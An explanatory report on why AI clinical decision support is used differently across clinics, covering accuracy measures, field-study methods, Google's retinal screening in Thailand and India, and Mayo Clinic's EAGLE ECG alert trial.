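# Why AI decision support is used differently from clinic to clinic: evidence from field studies

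## What clinical decision support is and how researchers study its use

A clinical decision support system is software that takes data about a patient and gives the person treating them advice, a risk score or an alert. Academic groups built the first ones in the 1970s, and most current systems run inside the electronic health record or on a web page beside it. A growing number use artificial intelligence. Developers test such software mainly for accuracy, but accuracy alone does not determine how a clinic will use it. Staff in one clinic may consult a tool for every patient while staff in another, with the same tool and the same training, stop opening it within a month. Researchers need a different kind of study to explain why, and this research has its own vocabulary.

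### What goes in and what comes out

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides these systems into three parts: a store of rules or a trained model, an engine that applies it to the patient's data, and a screen or message that gives the clinician the result. In a rule-based system, experts write the rules, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, show a warning." In an AI-based system, an algorithm derives the model from past data. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025), people can read and check written rules, whereas a learned model can pick up subtle patterns, but its reasoning is hard to inspect and it may reproduce errors and biases in the data.

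The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that people apply the term "clinical decision support" to anything from reminders and documentation templates to diagnostic support. Only a few of these kinds are relevant to this report.

A screening tool looks for a disease in people not yet diagnosed with it and separates those who need further tests from those who do not. The input is often a single measurement, such as a photograph of the back of the eye, and the output is close to a yes or no about one disease. A diagnostic assistant starts from a patient who has come in with a complaint. The Kenyan system described in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* is typical. When the clinician clicks a button, the software sends the symptoms, vital signs and history in the record to a language model. The model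 returns possible diagnoses, further tests to consider and treatment suggestions, any of which the clinician can reject.

An alert is a message that appears without anyone asking for it. It can carry any kind of advice, including the result of a screening tool. Alerts are a form of automatic support, whereas on-demand support appears only when the clinician asks for it. This difference matters a good deal in practice. Clinicians can easily forget about on-demand advice, and they are less likely to miss automatic advice, at least at first. But clinicians who see too many trivial warnings start to dismiss the important ones as well, a problem known as alert fatigue.

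Using the software also takes work, and clinic staff have to find time for it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies of AI tools. In seven of them, the tool gave staff extra tasks, such as opening and reading a dashboard, typing in patient data, photographing an eye or printing a report.

### Accuracy, and where it stops

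Three numbers usually describe how accurate a screening tool is. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the disease, and a tool that flags 45 of those 50 but also flags 95 of the 950 who are healthy. (The figures are invented.)

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags: 45 out of 50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool clears: 855 out of 950, also 90%.
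- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

So roughly two in three flagged patients are healthy, even though the tool is right nine times in ten. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. In a second clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 69%. Nurses in the two clinics would reasonably form quite different opinions of the same tool.

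None of the three numbers measures whether the tool produces a result or what staff do with it. Suppose the clinic with 50 ill patients runs the tool on only 800 of its 1,000 patients, because the nurse who knows the camera is away one day a week and some photographs are ungradable, meaning their quality is too low for the software to assess. If illness is equally common among the patients left out, 40 of the 50 ill patients are among the 800, and the tool flags 36 of them. If half of those 36 go for the further test and the rest decide that the hospital is too far away, the clinic finds 18 of its 50 cases, even though the tool's sensitivity is still 90%.

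### Watching, asking, counting

Researchers need a plan to compare against before they can say that staff use a tool in an unplanned way. The protocol is the written steps that staff are meant to follow, whether they come from a clinic, a health service or a research study. The workflow is the actual order of tasks in a clinic, who does each one and how long it takes. A workaround is a departure from the protocol, or from the tool's intended use, that staff adopt to get the work done or to spare a patient harm or cost.

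Workarounds can be hard to identify. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of studies of hospital nurses, sometimes had to rely on motive. For example, it counted skipping the check of a patient's identity band as a workaround when the nurse skipped it because of the time it took. A nurse might also simply forget the check, and a researcher who only observes cannot always tell the difference. This is one reason field studies combine methods.

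Observation means that a researcher sits in the clinic and watches people work. Prolonged observation, usually combined with interviews, is called ethnography. The scale varies, but *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) gives a fair idea of it. To study a tool meant to help prevent falls among older people in England, the lead author observed for more than 100 hours over six months and held 53 interviews. Observation is good for catching things that nobody would think to report, such as the lighting in the rooms where nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes. But it covers few places, and people who know they are being watched may behave better than usual.

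Semi-structured interviews use a prepared list of questions but let the interviewer follow up unexpected answers. They can show why people act as they do, which observation mostly cannot. The findings depend on participants' memory and candour, and on whom the researcher chooses to interview. One large review that Peek and colleagues summarise drew 70% of its findings from health professionals and only about 11% from patients, carers and the public. In a focus group, several people discuss the questions together, so the researcher can hear where colleagues agree or correct one another. However, a junior nurse may not contradict a senior doctor in the same group.

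A usage log is a record the software keeps of who used it, when and where. Logs cover every user for months, and staff do not change their behavior to look good in them. But a log entry for an opened screen is not evidence that anyone read it, and a log contains nothing about patients for whom the clinician decided not to use the software.

These methods can establish what people did, and often why. They cannot establish whether patients were better off for it. For that, researchers run trials, and with decision support they often run a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole clinics or care teams, not single patients, to have the tool or not. The reason is practical. A doctor who has the tool for one patient and not for the next will carry over what the first case taught. (Patients of one clinic also tend to resemble each other, and the statistics have to allow for that.)

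Some clinics in such a trial will hardly use the tool. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them, because it compares everyone assigned the tool with everyone not assigned it, regardless of use. This dilutes the apparent effect, but comparing the clinics that used the tool with those that did not would be worse. Clinics that take up a new tool may well have more staff or keener doctors, and their patients might have done better anyway. Intention-to-treat analysis instead estimates the effect of providing the tool, which is what a health service needs to know. A result of "no difference" is ambiguous, however, because the tool may not help or clinics may hardly have used it. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using the logs and fieldwork.

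### Two studies from before the AI tools

Research on how clinics adopt new technology is much older than the current tools, and much of it still applies. One review covered by Peek and colleagues compared rule-based with AI-based systems and found that most factors that helped or hindered rule-based systems also applied to AI-based ones. The exceptions were intellectual property, regulation and social attitudes.

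The classic case is Stephen Barley's 1986 study, *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, of two Massachusetts hospitals whose radiology departments received identical CT scanners (machines that build cross-sectional images from X-rays). Barley observed the radiologists (doctors who interpret scans) and the technologists (who operate the machines) before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what happened in some detail.

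The hospital that Barley called Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, plus two technologists who did not. For three weeks they worked things out together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through, and the technologists ended up quietly teaching their superiors. The radiologists, embarrassed and afraid of a serious mistake, became hostile and then withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make routine scanning decisions. At Urban, the other hospital, the radiologists were the ones who knew CT. Eight technologists came over from X-ray and other kinds of imaging, and the radiologists gave them orders without reasons, contradicted those orders and took over the controls. The technologists kept asking for directions because the ones they got made no sense to them, and the radiologists concluded that they were not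 trying to learn. Inexperienced radiologists eventually rotated through Urban as well, and the technologists gained some say, but the radiologists stayed in the room and kept more authority than those at Suburban.

Barley concluded that the scanner gave each department an occasion to renegotiate who did what, and that the outcome depended on the people and on what they already knew. Barley had also counted who made the operating decisions over time. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed those figures under different assumptions, such as a power curve in place of a straight line, and found that the two departments did not hand decisions to technologists at different rates. This seriously weakens the claim that the two hospitals ended up measurably different. It has much less effect on the account of how staff treated one another, which rests on months of observation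 rather than on the regression.

Bar-coded medication systems are closer to decision support, because they issue warnings. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software gives an alert if they do not match each other or the doctor's order. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in a formal exercise to list what could go wrong, and analysed a month of override logs from four of the hospitals.

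The researchers found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses taped spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs and carts, or wore them on belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some took several patients' drugs around on one cart. The causes were mostly mundane, such as wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dying batteries, computer carts too big to fit through the door, and sleeping patients whom nurses did not want to wake. According to the logs, staff overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted and 4.2% of the patients.

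Those percentages count overrides, which are entries in which the nurse recorded giving a drug without a confirming scan, so they are not the rate of workarounds. A nurse who scans a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb, for example, produces a normal scan and no override. Koppel and colleagues list the logs as a source of evidence on only 3 of the 15 types of workaround, and observation as a source on 13. Researchers with only the logs would have missed most of the behaviour, including some of the riskiest.

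Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds and judged that a given one might be beneficial, neutral or dangerous for the patient. They argued that repeating the rules to nurses might change little where the protocol was harder to follow than to evade. They still saw some value in the technology, since 23,828 mismatch alerts in one year at four of the hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were doing. The study did not measure harm to patients, so the number of errors the workarounds caused is unknown.

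### Choosing cases

Few studies have examined AI tools the way Koppel and colleagues examined barcodes. Peek and colleagues gathered 31 papers from 2022 and 2023 on putting AI decision support into practice. Of these, 22 reported what clinicians and others thought about the technology, and 3 tested whether a system was workable in real care. Naye and colleagues reviewed eleven primary-care studies, all from North America or Europe, and recorded none as reporting how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it. However, one of the eleven, a trial of ECG alerts at Mayo Clinic, did measure whether high-risk patients got the heart scan that the alert recommended.

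A useful case therefore needs clinicians who used the tool on real patients in their ordinary work, and evidence of both how accurate the tool was and what they did with it. Both conditions favour places that were willing to let researchers in, so these cases can't show how often AI tools go unused across health care. Six cases that meet both conditions and differ enough to be worth comparing are eye screening in Thailand, ECG alerts in the United States, AI stethoscopes in Britain, diagnostic assistants in rural China and in Kenya, and hospital alerts for sepsis and kidney injury in the United States and Britain.

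## One eye-screening system in eleven Thai clinics

The Thai case concerns diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. People often notice nothing until the disease is advanced. In the severe proliferative form, fragile new vessels grow on the retina, and half of untreated eyes go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Laser treatment and drug injections greatly lower that risk, so health services try to photograph the eyes of everyone with diabetes regularly to catch the disease early.

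Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic eye disease, but the country has only about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained a deep-learning system (a model that learns patterns from a large set of labelled images) to detect the disease in photographs. In December 2018, nurses in the national screening programme began trying the system on patients, and Google sent researchers to observe them.

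### Screening before the software

Under the old system, a nurse photographed each patient's retinas through the pupil with a fundus camera, then checked the pictures first. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found that nurses varied in how well they could read these pictures. Most felt able to tell whether the disease was present but did not know how to judge its severity. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." An ophthalmologist or retinal specialist, who usually worked somewhere else, therefore decided which patients needed to see an eye doctor.

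Nurses emailed the normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks of patients, and the specialist typically replied within one to two weeks. When a picture looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message instead and usually got an answer in days, occasionally in hours. MIT Technology Review reported that the whole process took up to ten weeks. That is plausible because the first patients in a batch had to wait for it to fill before the specialist saw their pictures.

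This process was slow, but the photographs could be emailed at any hour, so a bad internet connection hardly mattered, and nobody had to decide what to do about a blurred picture while the patient stood there. Its less obvious weakness was that the wait depended on whether the nurse spotted the disease. If the nurse missed it, the patient's pictures went into the slow batch with those of healthy people.

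### The new steps, and who studied them

With the software, patients were supposed to have an answer before they went home:

1. The nurse photographs the patient's eyes.
2. The clinic uploads the photographs to remote servers.
3. The software checks the quality of each photograph and gives no reading for an ungradable one.
4. If the photograph passes, the software looks for signs of disease, such as blocked or leaking blood vessels, and recommends for or against referral to an eye specialist.
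5. The nurse tells the patient the result.

In principle all this took less than ten minutes.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes eight months of regular visits to 11 clinics in Pathum Thani, which borders Bangkok, and Chiang Mai in the north. The researchers watched diabetes nurses run the eye screenings and interviewed them. A study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time, with patients who had agreed to close observation and medical supervision. Developers more often establish accuracy first and look at the clinic later, if at all. Because the two studies overlapped, the observers were able to get the rules changed while the accuracy study was still under way.

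Emma Beede was a user experience researcher at Google, which built the system. The health ministry was a partner, and Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, an eye doctor at Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, co-authored the paper, but Google was still studying its own product. Nurses talking to the maker's staff will probably go easy on the product, and the staff have reasons to favor good news, so the unflattering findings are more believable than the flattering ones. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool, but that is an anecdote from someone with a stake in it. Google published the reports of slow uploads and pointless referrals even though they ran against its interest.

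### How conditions varied

Lighting differed between clinics and affected the photographs. In a bright room the pupil narrows, so the camera captures less of the retina unless the nurse can darken the room or widen the pupil with drops. Beede mentions blurs and dark areas as the typical defects. An experienced clinician gets used to the pictures from a particular room and camera and learns to interpret them despite their faults, whereas the software applied one standard in all the clinics.

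Nurses also had little time for each picture. MIT Technology Review reports that they scanned dozens of patients an hour. At two dozen an hour, a nurse has two and a half minutes to seat each patient, line up the camera and photograph the eyes. Each retake of a poor photograph leaves less time for the next patient.

The internet connection was poor in several clinics, and under the new steps nurses needed it while patients were queuing rather than at the end of the day. One nurse complained that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes a patient, around five times as long as at the faster pace. Slow networks also led clinics to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. The software could cut a patient's wait for results from weeks to minutes in a clinic with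 a good connection, but it could lengthen the morning for everybody where the connection was poor. The same nurse said that patients liked the instant results and complained when the internet delayed them.

Overall, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), puts rejections in Thailand at 8% to 39% and also mentions lighting and connectivity. That range matters more to a nurse than the average does, because each rejection means an awkward conversation. A nurse who sees 8% of images rejected would reasonably regard an ungradable result as bad luck, while one who sees 39% rejected might conclude that the tool did not work.

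### Why a cautious system rejects a photograph

A blurred or dark patch in a photograph may cover the part of the retina where disease would show. If the software grades the photograph anyway, it may miss the damage and report a healthy eye, and the patient goes home reassured. To guard against this, the developers run a separate model before the one that looks for disease. Brant and colleagues explain that this first model rates the quality of the photograph, and that the developers set its threshold to protect the accuracy of the second model, which then receives only good photographs.

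An example with invented numbers shows what the threshold does. Suppose 1,000 patients have one photograph each, 800 clear and 200 poor, and the software would correctly assess 95% of the clear photographs and 80% of the poor ones.

| | Grade every photograph | Reject the poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a correct result | 920 | 760 |
| Patients with a wrong result | 80 | 40 |
| Patients with no result | 0 | 200 |
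| Accuracy among graded photographs | 92% | 95% |

The threshold halves the number of errors and raises accuracy, but it also leaves 200 people without an answer, 160 of whom would have received a correct one. Whether the threshold is worth using depends on what happens to those 200. A laboratory test uses stored images, so no one needs follow-up. In the Thai study, the protocol at first required automatic referral to an ophthalmologist for anyone without an answer.

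A patient whose photograph was rejected had to go to another clinic on another day. This was hard on people who could not easily take time off work or had no car, according to MIT Technology Review. The referral also worried patients, since someone sent to an eye specialist after a diabetes check will naturally suspect bad news. Nurses often believed the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, which made the referral hard to justify to the patient.

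Rejecting a fifth of images can also affect more than a fifth of patients. If each patient has one photograph per eye, and one rejected photograph is enough for a referral, then a 20% rejection rate affects at least 20% of patients (if every affected patient has both photographs rejected) and at most 40% (if each has only one rejected).

The referral rule was reasonable for a research study, because an ungradable image could hide a serious disease and a trial must not lose such a patient. But the rule treated a patient whose image was too dark the same way as a patient whose eye might be diseased, and referred both. The burden of a referral depended on how far away the ophthalmologist was, not on how accurate the software was.

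### What the nurses did about it

When the software rejected a picture, nurses retook it, or edited it and resubmitted it. According to MIT Technology Review, this sometimes wasted time. Retaking a photograph is good practice when there is time. Editing is a workaround and more doubtful, because brightening a dark patch may get the picture accepted without recovering the detail it hides. Nobody reported how often edited images passed, or whether any of the resulting readings were wrong.

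Some nurses dealt with the problem before it could arise, by discouraging patients from joining the study, as NZ Optics reports. The likeliest motive is that they wanted to spare people a journey that they expected to be pointless. If so, it was a workaround that no usage log could have recorded. (It also means that the people in the accuracy study were partly the nurses' selection, which may bias its results.)

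When Beede and colleagues asked the nurses what they expected from the tool, however, they named two benefits, neither of which was speed. They hoped to get better at their job by comparing their own readings with the software's. They also hoped it would help them with the doctors, because several nurses were frustrated that physicians at their clinics dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said, and another thought the system could confirm what the nurses already knew.

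This second use was not part of the system's official purpose, which was to tell patients whether they needed a specialist. The CT scanners Barley studied had shifted authority between technologists and radiologists, and the Thai nurses seem to have hoped for a similar shift. It is less clear that they got it, since the paper records these benefits as ones the nurses expected. The closest it comes to a result is Beede's statement that the system could give nurses the confidence to identify a positive screening on the spot, and that this led to quicker referrals, but Beede gives no figures.

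The two hopes also depended on how well a nurse could already read the photographs. A nurse who read them well had the most use for software that could support her judgement to sceptical doctors, but would also be the most annoyed when it rejected a picture that looked fine to her. A less skilled nurse had more to learn from the software and less reason to object. Skill at reading images, which had determined how long a patient waited under the old system, therefore probably also shaped what a nurse thought of the new one.

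### The amended protocol

After what they had seen, the researchers amended the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's medical records. The patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede says the change was meant to avoid unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety over a possible false positive.

The amendment changed only what happened after the software rejected a photograph, which was the part that nurses and patients had objected to. The model and its threshold stayed the same, and the software kept rejecting the same photographs. The new workflow also let a human reader use information that the software did not have. For example, a slightly dark photograph is much less worrying if the patient has well-controlled diabetes and had a clear result the year before than if they have had diabetes for twenty years and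 have never been screened.

Under the amendment, patients with ungradable photographs no longer got an answer on the day and had to wait for a distant specialist, as they had under the old system. If a fifth of images need a specialist, the software can relieve specialists of at most four-fifths of the reading. This remaining workload was easy to overlook during the study, because retina specialists were already checking every image as a safety measure. A national programme that adopted the amended rule would need more of their time, in a country that is short of retina specialists. Beede does not report how many journeys the change prevented, so nobody can compare that saving with the specialists' time.

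### How the system could be accurate and still reject a fifth of its images

The accuracy results came out two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The study covered nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients. It mainly measured how well the system identified vision-threatening disease, which includes severe and proliferative retinopathy and diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. It compared the system with the regional retina specialists who checked each image for safety, and a separate panel of retina specialists decided the correct diagnosis.

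| | Software | Specialists checking the images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Out of 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the software would find about 91 and the specialists about 85, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.024). These are very good results from working clinics, where nurses took the photographs.

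The two studies measured different things, so their findings can both be true of the same clinic at the same time. We don't need to assume that one study is wrong, or that the fieldwork recorded early problems that had gone away by the time of the trial.

Accuracy figures for such systems usually cover only gradable photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), an earlier Thai test, used only gradable images, and its findings are among the results that made the system look ready for clinics. As the invented example shows, a strict threshold even improves such figures, because it excludes the hardest pictures from the calculation. In the 2022 study, patients with ungradable images are counted in the referral total of 2,412 patients (31.5%), together with those who had retinopathy or macular oedema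 and those with poor eyesight.

A correct reading counts the same toward accuracy whether it took two minutes to arrive or the patient had been waiting since dawn. Accuracy also leaves out patients the study excluded because nurses could not photograph their eyes, and anyone a nurse had talked out of enrolling.

If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million patients and referred 31.5% of those screened, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or about 4,250 for each of its 200 retinal specialists. This is a rough upper estimate, since general ophthalmologists could see many of these people and nine sites may not represent the country. But it suggests that faster screening moves the queue from reading photographs to the hospital's eye department.

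Yuan and Lee, two ophthalmologists at the University of Washington who were not involved in the study, made a similar point in a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022). They accepted Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' accuracy results but considered nearly all the expected benefits unproven, including that patients would be more likely to go to the hospital if they heard the result on the spot. They also noted that the study did not define how the system would work in routine use. Its second readers were retina specialists, but the graders in the national programme are not, so a cheaper version with the ordinary graders might be less specific. They warned that more referrals would do little good where there was no specialist care. On this view, whether the system would help Thai patients keep more of their sight was still an open question.

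### The same software in India

Evidence from India partly shows how much of the Thai rejection rate was due to the clinics and how much to the software's caution. Google's system, under the name ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu by early 2025. Brant and colleagues randomly sampled 4,537 of these patients from 45 sites, with one photograph per patient, and had American ophthalmologists grade the same photographs.

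The software rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists judged 596 (13.1%) to be ungradable. Even if the software rejected all 596 of these, it also rejected at least 351 that the doctors could read, more than a third of its rejections. In this sample, poor pictures accounted for roughly 13 percentage points of the rejection rate and the strict threshold for about 8. If the proportions were similar in Thailand, nurses who thought a rejected photograph was readable would often have been right.

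Age mattered even more. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that older people more often have clouding in the eye and pupils that do not open fully. The Indian patients were 55 on average and those in the 2022 Thai study about 60, so a Thai clinic with equally good rooms and cameras could still have expected more rejections. A clinic with mostly elderly patients will have more trouble with the same tool than one with younger patients, and its nurses cannot fix that by improving their camera work.

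The Indian sites also handled bad photographs differently. Staff could take up to three pictures of each eye, and if all of them failed, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils. An ungradable eye led to a referral only after these steps. The effect of a referral on the patient depended on the site. At the large hospitals, an ophthalmologist examined every patient anyway, so a rejected photograph made hardly any difference. At the vision centres (small local eye clinics), an ophthalmologist reviewed cases by video or another remote link. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software alone, and they were the most similar to the Thai clinics.

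Among gradable photographs, the software did about as well as in Thailand, with a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 94.9% for sight-threatening disease. The positive predictive value was lower, at 67.9% against 79.2%, mainly because the disease was rarer, affecting 10.1% of the Indian patients with gradable photographs. For the severe and proliferative forms alone, which only 3.7% had, the positive predictive value was 50.7%. All the patients with these forms would still have been referred, because even the few whom the software graded too low scored high enough to need a referral.

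These results probably make the system look slightly better than it is, because Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which tends to exclude difficult ones. Several of them work for Google or its sister company Verily, which also took part in the programme. But they published the rejection rate next to the accuracy, and they acknowledged that ungradable images place a significant burden on patients and health services. They also noted that each institution could in principle adjust the threshold. A hospital with an ophthalmologist on site could keep it strict, while a clinic four hours from the nearest one might accept a few more errors to reduce wasted journeys. This choice is more medical and political than technical, and the Thai nurses had no say in it in 2020.

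### From research study to national programme

In 2023 Kasumi Widner and colleagues at Google published an article in *Nature Medicine* on what they had learned from putting the system into clinics. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* summarises it. Some of the lessons read like a response to the Thai fieldwork. The summary recommends training data that reflect real conditions, including image quality, whereas the developers had trained the system used in the Thai clinics on high-quality scans. It also says that fitting AI into an existing workflow is hard, and that a tool's best use may not be the one its developers intended. Clinics that adopted the system sometimes made unplanned changes to how they scheduled and educated patients. Google also advises developers to keep monitoring a system after launch, because the patients or the surroundings may change. The advice is sensible,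 but the summary lists principles without figures to show how much each one mattered.

In October 2024 Google announced that it was licensing the model to Forus Health and AuroLab, which make eye-care equipment, and to Perceptra, a Thai health-technology company. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* gives the partners' combined goal as 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. The partners first needed approval from local regulators. Google was also working with the Thai health ministry on cost-effectiveness and on a way for Perceptra to enter public hospitals.

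According to the same announcement, the system had been used for more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by then. Brant and colleagues give the same round figure for Tamil Nadu alone. Both numbers are too imprecise to calculate the difference, but nearly all of the system's use must have been in India. Six years after the first Thai nurses tried the software, it had become routine in India, where Aravind, a large eye hospital group, ran the screening and employed the ophthalmologists, while in Thailand it was still on its way into the public system.

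In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, Jackie Wang (2025), Google's country director, says Thailand's share of the ten-year goal is about 1 million screenings, free to patients. She also says that 6 million people in Thailand have diabetes. The partnership would average 100,000 screenings a year, enough to reach fewer than 2% of them annually, compared with a national goal of 60%.

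On 6 November 2026 the health ministry also signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes developing AI screening for retinal disease and expanding it from 2 million people to 4 million, as the Thai news site Sanook reported in *Health ministry and Bayer push AI screening for retinal disease* (2026, in Thai). The announcement does not name the software. If it rejected photographs at the rate Google's did in the eleven clinics, roughly 800,000 or more people in 4 million screenings would need a second photograph, a specialist's opinion or a trip to the hospital.

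## ECG alerts at Mayo Clinic: care teams that acted on them and teams that did not

Nurses in the Thai clinics had to take photographs for the software to assess, but clinicians at Mayo Clinic, a large American group of hospitals and clinics, did no extra work to get a result. They already recorded electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for many reasons, and in 2019 researchers began running software on those recordings to find patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. Clinicians only had to decide whether to order a follow-up scan, yet about half of the flagged patients did not get one.

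### From a routine recording to a suggested scan

The ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that leaves the heart's main pumping chamber with each beat. A low one often causes no symptoms at first. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) estimate that 1.4% to 2.2% of the general population have an ejection fraction below 40% without symptoms. Drugs given at that stage can delay heart failure and lower the risk of death. Thao and colleagues price the standard test, an ultrasound scan of the heart called an echocardiogram, at $1,801 and an ECG at $50. Scanning everyone would be far too expensive, so a cheap way to choose whom to scan is useful.

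Mayo's screening tool is a neural network that reads the ECG and returns a positive or negative result. A positive result is a reason to order the scan. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* tested a later, commercial version at four American sites and found a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. The positive predictive value was only 30.5% because just 7.9% of the patients had a low ejection fraction.

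The researchers also spent four months designing a short report to show clinicians the result in the patient's record (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019, *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*). They interviewed clinicians, watched them work, revised a series of prototypes and tested the report with five clinicians on real patient data.

### The EAGLE trial

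The researchers then tested the tool in EAGLE, a cluster-randomised trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). The trial assigned 120 primary care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin to receive the software's results or to continue usual care. The patients were 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG between August 2019 and March 2020.

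The trial paper reports 181 clinicians with the tool and 177 without, for a total of 358. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ECG AI-Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction (EAGLE)*, a copy of the registry entry, gives the same total. Mayo Clinic's press release, *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, gives 348, which is presumably an error.

The software analysed the ECGs in both groups, but only clinicians in the alert group saw the results. When a result was positive, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Clinicians who neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so got reminders, which were weekly according to Naye and colleagues. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction (50% or less) within 90 days of the ECG.

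| | Alert group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% |

The software flagged 6% of patients. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one in echocardiograms among all patients (p = 0.17). For every 1,000 patients, the alerts led to about five extra diagnoses, with little change in the total number of echocardiograms.

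The bottom row best shows how clinicians used the tool. Without any alert, 38% of the flagged patients had a scan anyway, because their clinicians had other reasons to order one. With the alert and the reminders, just under 50% did (343 of 692, according to Thao and colleagues), so the alerts account for roughly 80 of those scans. The extra scans seem to have been worthwhile, since about 22% of the flagged patients who were scanned in each group had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Of the diagnosed patients, 95.3% received at least one prescription, so most of the patients whom the tool might have helped but did not were those whose clinicians did not order a scan.

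EAGLE's result is good evidence that providing the alerts finds more cases, since the comparison includes the clinicians who ignored them. (A British trial of AI stethoscopes, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection*, found no such overall increase.) Naye and colleagues nevertheless rated EAGLE's risk of bias as high, partly because of how it measured its outcome. The trial counted a weak heart only if someone scanned it, and the clinicians who chose whom to scan knew which group they were in. The trial also does not show that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital, and a recent review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, notes that it was not designed to.

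### High and low adopters

Clinicians varied widely around the average of about 50%. Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, analysed 165 clinicians in the alert group. They defined adoption as ordering an echocardiogram after an alert, within three months according to AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF*. High adopters did so at least 64.3% of the time, as Cardiovascular Business reported. There were 41 high adopters and 124 low adopters.

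High adopters diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients and low adopters in 16.9%. Part of this twofold difference, which became the headline result, comes from how the groups were defined. High adopters were the clinicians who ordered the most scans, and a clinician can hardly diagnose a low ejection fraction without a scan. The difference is therefore weaker evidence for following the software's suggestions than it appears.

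The patients in the two groups probably differed too. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.5, but Rushlow and colleagues report 1.62, presumably after adjusting for differences between the groups. They also say, as quoted by AuntMinnie, that high adopters ordered only 35% more echocardiograms for flagged patients. High adopters therefore made twice as many diagnoses from 1.35 times as many scans, so each scan was about 1.5 times as likely to find something. A different mix of patients could explain that, but a greater willingness to order scans would not by itself.

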